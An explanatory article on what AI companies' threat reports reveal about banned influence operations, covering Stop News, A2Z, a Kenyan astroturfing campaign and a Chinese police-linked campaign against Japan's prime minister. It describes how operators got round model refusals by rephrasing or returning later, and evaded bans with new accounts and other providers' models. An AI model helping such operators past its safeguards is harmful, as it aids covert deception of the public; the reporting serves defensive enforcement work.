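# What AI companies' reports on banned influence operations show about enforcement

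## What an AI company's threat report contains

Since 2024, companies that develop large AI models have published threat reports, which describe users they banned for misuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first in February of that year. Anthropic, which makes Claude, followed in March 2025, and Google and others publish similar documents. The reports cover a lot of hacking and fraud, but many also describe influence operations, which are deceptive efforts to sway opinion or politics by people who hide their involvement. Examples include a fake local newspaper that a foreign government secretly runs, or a few hundred invented citizens who all praise the same minister. Nearly all of this information comes from the companies that banned the users, so it needs to be read with some care.

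Definitions of an influence operation vary a little. Nimmo's Brookings Institution paper *The Breakout Scale* (2020) counted any effort to influence public debate or political decisions that relies at least partly on covert activity. The content need not be false. Nimmo reserves "disinformation" for the deliberate spreading of falsehoods, so an accurate article under an invented journalist's name can be part of an influence operation, while a politician who lies on television under their own name is not running one. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) similarly defines these operations by hidden identity or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which operators "typically" conceal where the activity comes from. It can therefore include people who used Claude to write for Sputnik and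 RT, which are widely known to be Russian outlets.

A provider is a company that develops a model and offers access to it. A hosted model runs on the provider's servers, so the provider can see how people use it and cut off their access. An open-weight model is one that anyone can run on their own machine by downloading its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Its developer cannot see that use and has no account to close, so the bans in threat reports concern hosted models.

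People use a hosted model through a chat app or through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An API customer connects software to the model, and the people who use that software are its end users. The customer and the end user can be the same person. Anthropic found that a single operator in Bangladesh had a program that called Claude's API and received 15 headlines, 3 invented stories and 15 prompts for an image generator each time. But an API customer may also be a firm with its own clients, in which case the provider deals with the firm and may never learn who the clients are.

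### What a provider sees and what a platform sees

The people running an influence operation have to choose a target and a message, write the material, set up accounts to carry it, and get it in front of people. In larger organisations, someone then reports the results to a boss or a paying client. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) describes the company's place in this sequence as intermediate. Operators mostly came to ChatGPT after they had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but before they had finished material to publish. Email and internet companies come before that point in the sequence, and social media platforms come after it.

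Providers often can't see how an operation was planned, because operators do the planning in their own heads and documents. The person behind a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic described in 2026 had already chosen the topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked Claude only to turn them into batches of exactly 50 tweets that would pass for spontaneous grassroots opinion. Users working for three Iranian state propaganda bodies, by contrast, had Claude draft doctrine manuals, campaign plans and databases of targets, so Anthropic could read their plans.

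An AI company sees an influence operation most clearly when the operator is using the model to write, because the company has both the request and the model's answer. The operator may state a deception in the request that isn't apparent from the posts themselves, for example by asking the model to make 50 posts look unconnected. The company sees only part of what happens with fake accounts. OpenAI saw one operation request biographies for its social media personas and another generate their profile pictures, but the platform that hosts the accounts sees when they signed up, what they post and whom they answer.

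An AI provider can see little of what happens to its model's output after publication. Anthropic says its visibility into content "ends once it's live". Its investigators then have to search the open internet for text they recognise and rely on researchers and other companies. The Bangladeshi operator produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. Matching videos appeared on several channels, but Anthropic could not identify all the channels that had carried the output. A social media platform, by contrast, can observe the posts and their audience directly, but usually only once the material is already circulating, and it has to infer the instructions behind them.

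The last stage, reporting to superiors, used to be almost impossible for outsiders to observe, but some operators now also use chatbots to write these reports. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, has a heading for "internal reporting" in both of its cases. A social media platform would not normally come across such documents while moderating posts. They reveal an operation's aims and organisation but are much less reliable about its results, because their writers want to look successful. Anthropic was similarly unable to verify figures from a commercial operation in Malaysia, whose own dashboards showed engagement in the millions for one official's account.

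### Refusals, bans and publication

When a model refuses a request, the user can type another unless the company does something more. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, the user switched to a version that relied on anonymous sources. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later came back for help polishing a status report on what appeared to be the same campaign. Refusals do sometimes expose operators. OpenAI found that some had carelessly published the model's refusal messages on social media and on their own websites.

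An AI company's ban closes an account or a group of linked accounts, which stops both harmful and harmless requests from them. It has no effect outside the company's own service. When OpenAI banned accounts belonging to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, it wrote that it had disrupted "the activity, not the company". Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had also found STOIC, banned it from its platforms and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. A ban also doesn't prevent the same people from signing up again. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts, and Anthropic wrote that it expected further attempts and had built detection for them.

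Companies can also share their findings, either privately or in a public report. The useful part is the indicators, such as web domains, account names and other traces that let others recognise the same operation. In August 2024 Microsoft exposed a set of domains that it attributed to an Iranian operation known as STORM-2035. OpenAI used that report to investigate, found related ChatGPT accounts, and saw that the same people were also generating posts for X and Instagram. It shared this with other companies. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account belonged to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a link nobody had made publicly before.

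Publicizing an influence operation may weaken it, but, as Nimmo noted in 2020, publicity can also introduce it to people who would otherwise never have come across it.

### How OpenAI lays out a case

OpenAI divides its standard case study into actor, behaviour, completions and impact. It adapted the first three from a scheme it credits to Graphika, a firm that studies online networks, changing the third heading from "content" to "completions". A completion is what a model returns in answer to a prompt, so the third part covers only what ChatGPT produced for the operation rather than what the operation published.

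A case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) illustrates these parts. The company named it "Nine—emdash Line", after China's disputed nine-dash boundary in the South China Sea and the long dashes in the generated posts.

Under "actor", OpenAI wrote that it had banned a small network of accounts "potentially affiliated" with an operation from China. The social media accounts resembled those of Spamouflage, a long-running pro-Chinese network, but OpenAI found no technical link. Outsiders can check the actor section least, because it can depend on account data that only the provider holds.

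"Behaviour" covers what the users did. They generated social media posts in bulk, mostly for X, asked for lists of common Tibetan names, and wanted advice on how to start a TikTok challenge. "Completions" covers the output: English posts about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage and against the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, and Cantonese comments that attacked figures in Hong Kong's democracy movement. OpenAI also recorded that a video supposedly showing Marcos taking drugs was not made with its model. In one instance, an operator posted criticism of the Hong Kong activists and then generated a reply, for a second account, that praised them.

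The "Impact" part describes the network's audience, which was very small. Often the only replies came from other accounts in the network. This part also reports that some of the network's X accounts, which the Philippine news site Philstar.com discovered independently, kept operating after OpenAI closed the ChatGPT accounts behind them.

The layout varies. In October 2026, OpenAI kept the headings "actor" and "impact" but put others, such as "planting articles" and "mass commenting", between them. Anthropic gives key findings first, then how the operators used Claude, then what the company did about it and, in most cases, a list of indicators.

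### The Breakout Scale

Both companies rate reach on the scale that Nimmo proposed at Brookings. Nimmo argued that investigators looking at a live operation cannot measure whether it changed anybody's mind, because they don't know what the operators wanted and too many other things affect opinion at the same time. Raw traffic doesn't show this either. Press reports that 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency showed little except that the agency's operation was big. Investigators can, however, observe whether a message spreads beyond the place where the operators planted it, which Nimmo calls the insertion point. A breakout occurs when people outside the operation carry the message into a new community.

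| Category | Condition | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, no breakout | A Polish Twitter campaign in 2017 that produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes and fell to zero within a couple of hours |
| Two | One platform with breakout, or several platforms without it | Spamouflage, with hundreds of accounts on three platforms and reactions only from one another |
| Three | Several platforms, with breakouts on them | The "Pizzagate" and QAnon conspiracy theories before the mainstream press picked them up |
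| Four | Mainstream media carry the message | An Iranian fake website whose false story about Qatar's World Cup Reuters briefly reported |
| Five | A celebrity or prominent politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters, who falsely called Syria's White Helmets rescue group fake |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | Russia's theft and leak of Democratic Party emails in 2016, after which the party's chair resigned |

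Operations tend not to stay in Category Three for long, because a story that spreads that well soon attracts journalists. Their coverage counts towards Category Four whether it is hostile or friendly. The scale rates an operation at one moment, and the rating can change. According to Nimmo, the Internet Research Agency had little organic breakout in 2014, reached the top of the scale in 2016, and had only limited breakout on a single platform by October 2019.

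Even a rating of Six does not show that an operation had much effect. In May 2016 the agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and told demonstrators on one side to bring their guns, which qualifies as a call for violence. Fewer than a dozen people came to the anti-Muslim rally and about 60 to the one against it, and nobody was hurt.

The companies apply the categories slightly differently. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but also wrote that it had no evidence of a wider audience beyond the accounts that posted them. Under Nimmo's definitions, that looks like Category Two, which is where OpenAI placed "Nine—emdash Line" on similar facts. A difference of one category between two companies' reports may therefore not reflect any difference between the operations. Nimmo, who devised the scale, has since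 joined OpenAI, one of its main users, as a principal investigator and is named as an author on its October 2025 report.

Some operations also are not meant to reach a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that are meant to go viral and fits others poorly. In one of Anthropic's cases, an operator whom the company links to officials of the United Arab Emirates ghost-wrote testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council. The audience that mattered was one room of diplomats, and counting platforms does little to show whether they listened.

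### The reports since 2024

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (February 2024) covered five hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but no influence operations. OpenAI first reported on influence operations in May 2024, when it described five: two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. It rated none of them above Category Two. By October 2024 OpenAI had counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since the start of the year, and by October 2025 it had counted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

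Those totals cover more than influence operations. The figure of 20 already included hacking, and the figure of 40 covers every kind of network that OpenAI had banned and reported, including scams. Only two of the seven case-study sections in OpenAI's October 2025 report are about influence operations. Three are about cyber operations, one is about scams, and one is about accounts linked to Chinese government bodies.

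Anthropic started with a single influence case, a commercial service that ran more than a hundred social media bot accounts for its clients, which it described in *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025). In September 2026 the company published nine cases. These cover fourteen separate operations, because Anthropic counts four Russian state-media operations as one case and three Iranian ones as another.

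OpenAI published more often in 2026. It issued reports in February and June. In August it described a Russian campaign that promoted a fake "sovereignty" index, according to Paganini's *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (2026). In October it added the two "false front" operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

These figures can't show how fast abuse is growing, because they cover only what the companies found and then chose to publish. OpenAI called its October 2024 cases "a sample", and Anthropic wrote that it had picked the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. A larger team of investigators would raise the numbers even if the amount of abuse stayed the same. In 2024, Josh Goldstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, urged people not to "over-index" on OpenAI's first influence report, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*.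 None of the published totals includes an estimate of how many operations the companies missed.

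## Stop News and A2Z: what banned operators did next

After a ban, some operators return to the same provider through new accounts, which OpenAI calls recidivism. Others switch to a different model (substitution), and some presumably give up. Threat reports seldom follow an operator long enough to show which of these happened. Three cases show more than most: Stop News, a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT; A2Z, a commercial network that later appeared on Claude; and a Kenyan campaign that Anthropic found after OpenAI warned it about a returning operator.

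### The first Stop News ban

In August 2024 Meta said it had removed Facebook accounts that promoted Russia's role in French-speaking Africa and criticised France, according to AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*. OpenAI used the indicators in Meta's threat report to find a cluster of ChatGPT accounts of Russian origin, and banned them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), published that October, named the operation after "newstop", a brand that two of its websites used.

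Most of what the ChatGPT accounts produced was not political. Their long articles in English and French appeared on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and the UK. One of the British sites seems to have carried only ordinary news, sport and culture, while another mixed such items with criticism of Ukraine and of British support for it. The French articles were often about West African music and occasionally attacked France's handling of the Paris Olympics. The same users also wrote advertising in Russian, including a welcome page for a renovation company in St Petersburg and a reply in another company's name to a customer's review. OpenAI had no indication that either company was involved in the influence operation, but its investigators thought the mix of work looked like a marketing firm's.

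The operation illustrated many of its articles and tweets with bright, cartoon-like images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI thought the operators used the images to attract attention, and it saw no sign that they meant to fake evidence of real events. Even with the images, most posts got few or no likes, comments or shares.

Most of the X accounts had fewer than a hundred followers, and Meta counted a combined following of 2,100 on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI nevertheless rated Stop News in Category Three of the Breakout Scale because notices on other people's websites described "information partnerships" between the operation's British news brands and a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian group of chambers of commerce. If the notices were genuine, the operation had deceived real organisations into dealing with its fake newspapers.

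### Who was behind it

In June 2025 the French agency VIGINUM, which monitors foreign interference online, published a joint report on the network with the British Foreign Office and the EU's diplomatic service. They called it "AI-Freak" and linked it to African Initiative, a Russian news agency that works openly in Africa and that they believe the Russian state directs. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, confirmed that AI-Freak was the network Meta and OpenAI had already found.

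AFP reported that VIGINUM thought African Initiative had probably subcontracted the work to a web marketing company, which fits what OpenAI guessed from the advertising. According to VIGINUM, the sites also ran several thousand articles about cinema, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to the sites. But according to State Media Monitor's *African Initiative* (2025), nobody has established that African Initiative used AI in its own journalism.

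According to AFP, VIGINUM found that the websites had apparently been inactive since December 2024, about two months after OpenAI announced its ban. Meta had removed the Facebook accounts in the summer, and the EU sanctioned African Initiative in December (on the 16th, according to State Media Monitor). Any of these actions, or the end of a contract, could have led the contractor or its client to pause.

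### The return to ChatGPT

The pause either ended or never covered the whole operation. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (October 2025) describes a new set of banned ChatGPT accounts that wrote for the same supposed news outlets in Africa and the UK. One of the images they generated appeared on the operation's main Africa-focused X account. An imitator could not have posted there, so the users were either the original operators or people working with them. An AI-generated newsreader connected to the operation was already praising Russia on TikTok in January 2025, when VIGINUM believed the websites were idle. OpenAI does not date the new website articles, so they may have appeared after VIGINUM stopped looking.

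The themes had hardly changed. The accounts criticised France and the United States in French, attacked Ukraine and its supporters in English, and wrote advertisements for Russian businesses, now including unlicensed online gambling. They also wrote promotional articles that listed Newstop Africa alongside legitimate news outlets, probably to make it look respectable.

The format had changed. The users now asked for few images and put more effort into text, much of it for short news videos. Typically they pasted in a long Russian text, had ChatGPT turn it into a script and translate the script into French, and then asked for a description and hashtags to help people find the video. Some of the scripts were used on a YouTube channel tied to the Newstop Africa website. Others were used on YouTube and TikTok channels without the Newstop Africa brand, where an artificial newsreader introduced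 footage of African events.

For the most elaborate videos, the users split a Russian script into two-sentence pieces and asked ChatGPT to write a video generator prompt for each. OpenAI matched one set of these prompts to scenes in a TikTok video that praised Russia's Africa Corps, the force that succeeded the Wagner Group in Africa. It concluded that the operators were using other companies' tools but could not tell which. A French caption in the finished video had "ces" instead of "ses", a mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had checked it.

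Operators can have practical reasons to write prompts for another company's tool, even if they haven't been banned. The Bangladeshi operator described earlier had Claude write image prompts because, as Anthropic explained, Claude could not make images, and the operator probably used the prompts in a model that could. The Stop News operators may have chosen a video tool for equally practical reasons. Their prompts show that they were using several companies' models at once while they still had working ChatGPT accounts. Losing one provider would therefore have disrupted part of their production, but they already knew how to use alternatives.

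### The fall in AI-generated images

VIGINUM also noticed the change, and OpenAI quotes its finding that the use of AI-generated images had "fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI published their reports. This is some of the better evidence that enforcement changed an operator's behaviour, because VIGINUM is a government agency that looked at the published material and had no ban of its own to defend.

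The reason for the fall is less clear. Losing access to DALL·E could explain it for a while, but the operators later got back into ChatGPT and still made few images, so they seem to have preferred to do without them. They may have read OpenAI's 2024 report, which called their use of imagery unusually prolific, and cut back because the images now made them easy to recognise. In that case, the fall would be due more to the report's publication than to the ban. Or they may have noticed that hardly anyone liked the pictures and that video did better. Also, if the websites did stop in December 2024, VIGINUM had only about two months of their output after OpenAI's report to compare with what came before.

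### The audience, and a corrected rating

The new videos reached more people than the old tweets, though not very many. In August 2025 the main Newstop Africa account on X had 172 followers, and OpenAI found no post of its with more than four retweets. The two channels with the AI newsreader had about 1,900 followers each. On YouTube the newsreader's 50 videos had about 255,000 views in total, or about 5,100 each. On TikTok the 56 videos averaged 105 likes, and their views ranged from 87 to 63,300.

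The videos had a quarter of a million views, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared them or that any news outlet had cited them. The view counts may also be too high. VIGINUM had accused the operation of using "malign techniques" to boost its views, AFP reported, but it made that accusation before OpenAI published these figures.

OpenAI lowered its rating of Stop News from Category Three to Category Two in the same report because the original rating relied partly on contacts with real people that were probably fictional. VIGINUM and independent researchers showed that the operators had exploited technical flaws in outside websites to add the partnership notices without the administrators' knowledge. The church, the school and the chambers of commerce had probably never agreed to any partnership. The lower rating is a better estimate of how far the operation had spread all along,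 and does not mean that Stop News shrank after the ban.

So the ban kept these operators off ChatGPT for less than a year. OpenAI does not say when the new accounts opened or how long they ran before it closed them, so it is unclear how much the ban hindered the operators. An operator who gets one week of use out of each new account is hindered far more than one who works undisturbed for ten months.

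### A2Z goes quiet

A2Z was a network of fake commenters on X and Facebook whose operators used OpenAI's API. The name refers to their frequent praise for Azerbaijan and their use of AI at almost every stage. According to OpenAI's *Operation “A2Z”* (2024), the models wrote the personas' biographies, analysed other people's posts, drafted replies in many languages and proofread them. OpenAI identified around 150 accounts and suspected there were more. It thought an operation of this size would once have needed a large team, which would have brought expense and a risk of leaks.

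The accounts' opinions varied so much that OpenAI suspected a commercial service was running them. Many comments defended Azerbaijan's human-rights record or recommended the country to Europeans as an energy supplier. One group of accounts presented the United Arab Emirates as a safe place to invest, often by contrast with political instability in the United States. One persona on X was an American liberal who criticised Donald Trump, while another account in the network told a real person that everyone had to support Trump "more than ever". Some of the Facebook accounts posted in French in support of the far-right National Rally.

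The operation had a small audience. The most popular X account OpenAI found had 222 followers, and most had around 20. Real people sometimes replied, if only to disagree, so OpenAI put the operation at the top end of Category Two.

OpenAI cut off the operators' access in early June 2024. The social media accounts it had identified then stopped posting and did not resume during that summer's EU, UK and French parliamentary elections. Some started again in late August. OpenAI argued that relying on one model for so many tasks had made the operators unusually vulnerable, because a single ban interrupted all of those tasks.

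A2Z's silence of roughly eleven weeks is a better argument for bans than anything that happened to Stop News. The accounts were on X and Facebook, so OpenAI's ban did not close them, and a person could have kept writing comments by hand, but apparently nobody did. However, OpenAI shared what it knew with other companies at about the same time, and their actions may have contributed. A commercial operator might also have lost a client or taken the summer off. And the elections may have mattered less to the operators than the timing suggests, because much of their work was about Azerbaijan.

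When the accounts resumed posting, a small number of their posts looked AI-generated, and OpenAI determined that the text had not come from its models. If those posts were AI-generated, the operators had found a replacement for OpenAI's models within three months.

### The same operator on Claude

In April 2025, Anthropic reported its first influence case, a commercial bot service with more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. This was influence-as-a-service, in which a private operator sells influence operations to clients. The clients were in several countries, none of them the United States, and each client had its own set of political messages. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm that any government was paying.

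Claude wrote the personas' comments in the appropriate languages, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. It also decided whether each persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a real user's post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. Anthropic considered this decision-making the most novel part of the case. In a simpler operation, a person has to read through the posts and pick the ones worth answering, which takes a lot of time when there are 100 accounts to run.

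None of the content went viral, and that does not seem to have been the aim. The operator promoted moderate political views and tried to keep the accounts active over a long period. Anthropic wrote that the operation "engaged with" tens of thousands of authentic accounts. That figure measures how many people the personas approached, but not how many responded or changed their minds.

In its October 2025 report, OpenAI linked this operation to the actor behind A2Z and said that Anthropic's detailed reporting had made the connection possible. Each company had seen one part of the operator's history, so a ban alone, without a public report, would not have helped OpenAI connect them. OpenAI did not set out its evidence for the link, so readers have to take it on trust. The two accounts are at least compatible, since both companies described a similar number of personas on the same two platforms,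 with politics that changed to suit the customer.

The link shows that the operator had access to at least two companies' models and kept operating after one of them banned it. The order of the two reports suggests that A2Z moved to Claude because OpenAI had banned it, but neither company has published the date when the operator first used Claude. The operator could have had accounts with both from the beginning. There is also no evidence that the AI-generated posts of late August 2024 came from Claude. They could have come from any model except OpenAI's.

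It is equally hard to say whether the operator was better or worse off on Claude. Claude seems to have played a larger role in running the accounts than OpenAI's models did, but OpenAI did not describe A2Z's software in enough detail to compare them properly. The numbers of accounts can't be reliably compared either, because OpenAI gave a partial count and Anthropic gave only a minimum.

### A warning about a Kenyan operator

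The Kenyan case, which Anthropic calls GTG-54004, began when OpenAI privately told Anthropic about activity by repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then looked among its own users for suspicious political activity in Kenya and found the account, mentioned earlier, that was producing tweets in batches of 50.

This was astroturfing, or faking grassroots support. A large share of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 general election, and attacked the former president Uhuru Kenyatta and the politician Rigathi Gachagua. Anthropic thought the campaign was plausibly aligned with the ruling coalition but found no evidence that the government was involved.

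The operator also did ordinary marketing under the names "SHANKI" and "Elkins Marketer", using the same template for retail brands. In one job, the operator turned a shop's promotional message into a batch of seemingly spontaneous tweets, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic noted that Kenyan agencies commonly pay local influencers to push a message in this way. Someone in that business treats a politician like any other client and has to work around the loss of an AI account to fill the next order. Stop News and A2Z also appear to have been commercial, which may help explain why all three persisted.

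Anthropic rated the campaign Category One. Claude had formatted the posts for several platforms, but Anthropic saw them on just one, where they circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers.

Anthropic's description implies that an operator whom OpenAI had banned before was using both companies' services. Anthropic does not say whether the Claude account came before or after OpenAI's first ban, or whether the same person held the accounts at both companies. It never learned who was behind the campaign. The case does show that a warning from one provider can lead another to an operator it had not yet banned. OpenAI's tip got the operator removed from a second service, which OpenAI's own ban could not have done.

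### Operators nobody saw again

OpenAI has reported other operations returning. In February 2025 it banned five ChatGPT accounts whose tweets and articles had appeared on sites and accounts publicly linked to two Iranian operations, the International Union of Virtual Media and STORM-2035. It had already disrupted both in 2024, according to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025). The five accounts had generated only a small amount of material.

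Known returns like these cannot show how often banned operators come back, because the networks that OpenAI reported once and never mentioned again may not have stopped. Some may have given up, but others may have returned unnoticed, moved to a provider that publishes no threat reports, or downloaded an open-weight model and continued on their own computers. OpenAI cannot distinguish between these outcomes, because in each case the old accounts are closed and it has found no new ones.

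The known returns are probably unusual as well. Stop News was easy to recognise because it kept its brand and its X account. An operator who started again with new websites, new personas and a different subject might well appear in a later threat report as a new operation, and two bans of the same people would then count as separate successes.

Investigators can partly get around this problem by watching an operation's public accounts after the ban, as OpenAI did with A2Z. They can then see whether the known accounts stop posting and for how long, even if the operator has left the provider's service. They can't see activity on accounts that nobody has linked to the operation. Only some of A2Z's accounts resumed posting in August 2024, and the operator may have abandoned the rest or replaced them.

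## China's "cyber special operations": refused by ChatGPT, carried out anyway

When ChatGPT refuses a request, OpenAI rarely finds out whether the user went ahead anyway. It did in the Chinese case mentioned earlier, because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit the progress report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) links the account to "an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement". Several news outlets called this person an official, which is slightly more than OpenAI claimed. OpenAI does not explain how it identified the user, and CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* pointed out that all the company's evidence of ChatGPT use comes from a single account.

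"Cyber special operations" was the user's own term. It covered influence operations and harassment aimed at China's critics, both inside the country and abroad.

### The plan against Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, Sanae Takaichi was about to become Japan's prime minister and had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user asked ChatGPT to help develop a campaign to discredit her and supplied six elements for it. The campaign would post and amplify negative comments, attack her position on immigration, partly by emailing Japanese politicians complaints from fake foreign residents, and create online pressure over the cost of living. It would also accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about American tariffs to distract people from Japan's relations with China, and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

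ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests for a while. At the end of October the user asked it to polish a status report on a campaign against Takaichi that was already under way. The report covered five of the six topics and left out Inner Mongolia. It also contained new details, such as a request to unnamed Japanese influencers for support and a set of hashtags the operators had launched.

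The overlap between the two documents is good evidence that this was the campaign ChatGPT had refused to help plan. It also shows that the user had most of the plan before asking.

ChatGPT seems to have done the editing, since OpenAI wrote that the user "used ChatGPT to edit periodic status reports" on the wider operations. The model may have treated this differently from the plan because editing an internal report doesn't produce anything for the public to read.

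### Matching the user's claims to public posts

Investigators could search for the campaign's hashtags. OpenAI found one, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, starting in late October. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the harm American tariffs were doing to Japanese farmers, two of the topics in the status report. The dates also fitted. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, the day someone created a YouTube channel for the campaign, and other accounts were created around the same time.

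In November some accounts began posting the same memes with a slightly different hashtag that had the same meaning but was more natural Japanese. The YouTube channel had used both hashtags, on different copies of one video. OpenAI inferred that the operators had corrected their own wording.

An account on X connected this campaign to the user's other claims. On 19 November it posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January 2025 to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". Some of the replies insulted Li and the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders. The user had separately told ChatGPT about attacks on both.

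The user also claimed that the teams had built a website to publish personal information about more than 20 dissidents, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was the logo of Revealscum, a site that OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage. In 2023, Meta had attributed Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, so the match also supports OpenAI's description of the user.

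The hashtag is stronger evidence than the website. OpenAI had already exposed Revealscum, so an outsider could have read about it and taken the credit. But hardly anyone had seen the hashtag, and the user wrote about it within days of its first appearance.

### Claims that OpenAI could not confirm

Investigators found consistent but inconclusive evidence for some of the user's claims. The user described a hoax in which operators announced the dissident Jie Lijian's death, with a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a hoax in 2023, and OpenAI found an X account from that time that called itself Jie's funeral committee. OpenAI could not tell who ran the account.

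The user also claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's replies. OpenAI saw that X had restricted Hui's account and found several accounts with the same name and picture in searches. Only X could confirm whether the complaints were filed and whether they caused the restriction.

Claims about offline activity are even harder to check. One is that operators posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident in the United States that their public statements had broken the law. Another is that operators forged documents from a US county court to get a platform to take down content. The user quoted a Chinese security official who admitted that the forgery attempt had never been completed but thought the method had potential.

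Some of the tactics have support from outside the company. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents abroad and of hacking into their livestreams, which the ChatGPT user also described. This makes the overall account more believable but does not confirm the individual incidents.

### Size and results

The user asked for help with a report claiming that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations. Other updates mentioned similar teams elsewhere, and OpenAI concluded that at least hundreds of operators worked across China. The operators supposedly had more than 100 tactics to choose from.

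In one update, the user recorded that their unit had posted over 50,000 times on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of these posts, under 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. Even those may not have reached many real people, because networks like this can share their own material. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, describes Chinese-linked accounts that had almost no followers but received thousands of replies and reposts from other fake accounts.

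The Takaichi campaign got little engagement. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within the first few days, so OpenAI probably found only what was left. By late November, none of the YouTube videos OpenAI checked had more than four views. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the tweets typically had no likes, replies or shares. OpenAI did not rate the campaign on the Breakout Scale, but it would fall in Category Two because it was on several platforms and had no breakout.

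People who write status reports tend to make their own work look good, so the poor engagement figures and lost accounts are easier to believe than the operators' claims to have silenced dissidents. But a unit might exaggerate its account losses to explain disappointing results.

OpenAI argued in its newsletter that anyone who measures China's influence operations by likes and retweets is "missing the point". This argument is not very persuasive for the Takaichi campaign, which needed an audience to turn the Japanese public against a politician. It makes more sense for the harassment of dissidents, where a threat needs to reach only one person. The user claimed that some targets had posted less or given up. When OpenAI checked at the end of November, Li, Hui and a pro-Taiwan account the user had named as a target were all still active on X.

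### Outside evidence and official replies

Other researchers found Chinese-linked accounts attacking Takaichi a few months later, around the February 2026 parliamentary election, which she won by a landslide. Reuters reported that FDD had identified 35 accounts on X and nine Tumblr channels that portrayed her as corrupt and militaristic. They belonged to a network of at least 327 accounts with targets in several countries. Some accounts posed as local citizens, but FDD used X's location feature to find that several were in Hong Kong or had connected through the Android app for China.

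Japanese newspapers reported larger numbers. The Nikkei counted about 400 Chinese-linked accounts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election*. Asia Business Daily also cited a Yomiuri Shimbun report on an analysis of 3,000 suspicious accounts created between 19 and 24 January, about a week before the official announcement of the election. These counts may overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

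Google, which has its own investigators, told Reuters that Spamouflage (also called Dragonbridge) had become notably more assertive in Asia and was targeting Japan's political leaders. These findings make it more plausible that Chinese police were running a campaign against Takaichi in October, but they concern later activity, and none of them connects that activity to the ChatGPT user or the user's unit.

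A study by the Yomiuri and the Japanese company Sakana AI began closer to the time. They analysed 400,000 posts critical of Japan and, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Media*, found a surge on 13 and 14 November, about six days after Takaichi suggested that Japan might intervene if China attacked Taiwan. The Yomiuri thought the Chinese government had probably directed the surge, but it could also reflect real people's anger, since China summoned the Japanese ambassador then. The hashtag campaign had started before the surge and was tiny by comparison.

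China denied OpenAI's account. On 26 February, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was "not familiar with what you mentioned" and saw no basis for the accusation, according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. The next day she called the allegations completely groundless, according to Jiji Press' *OpenAI Reports Chinese Official Tried to Attack Takaichi* (2026). Neither answer appears in the ministry's English transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026* and its counterpart for 27 February.

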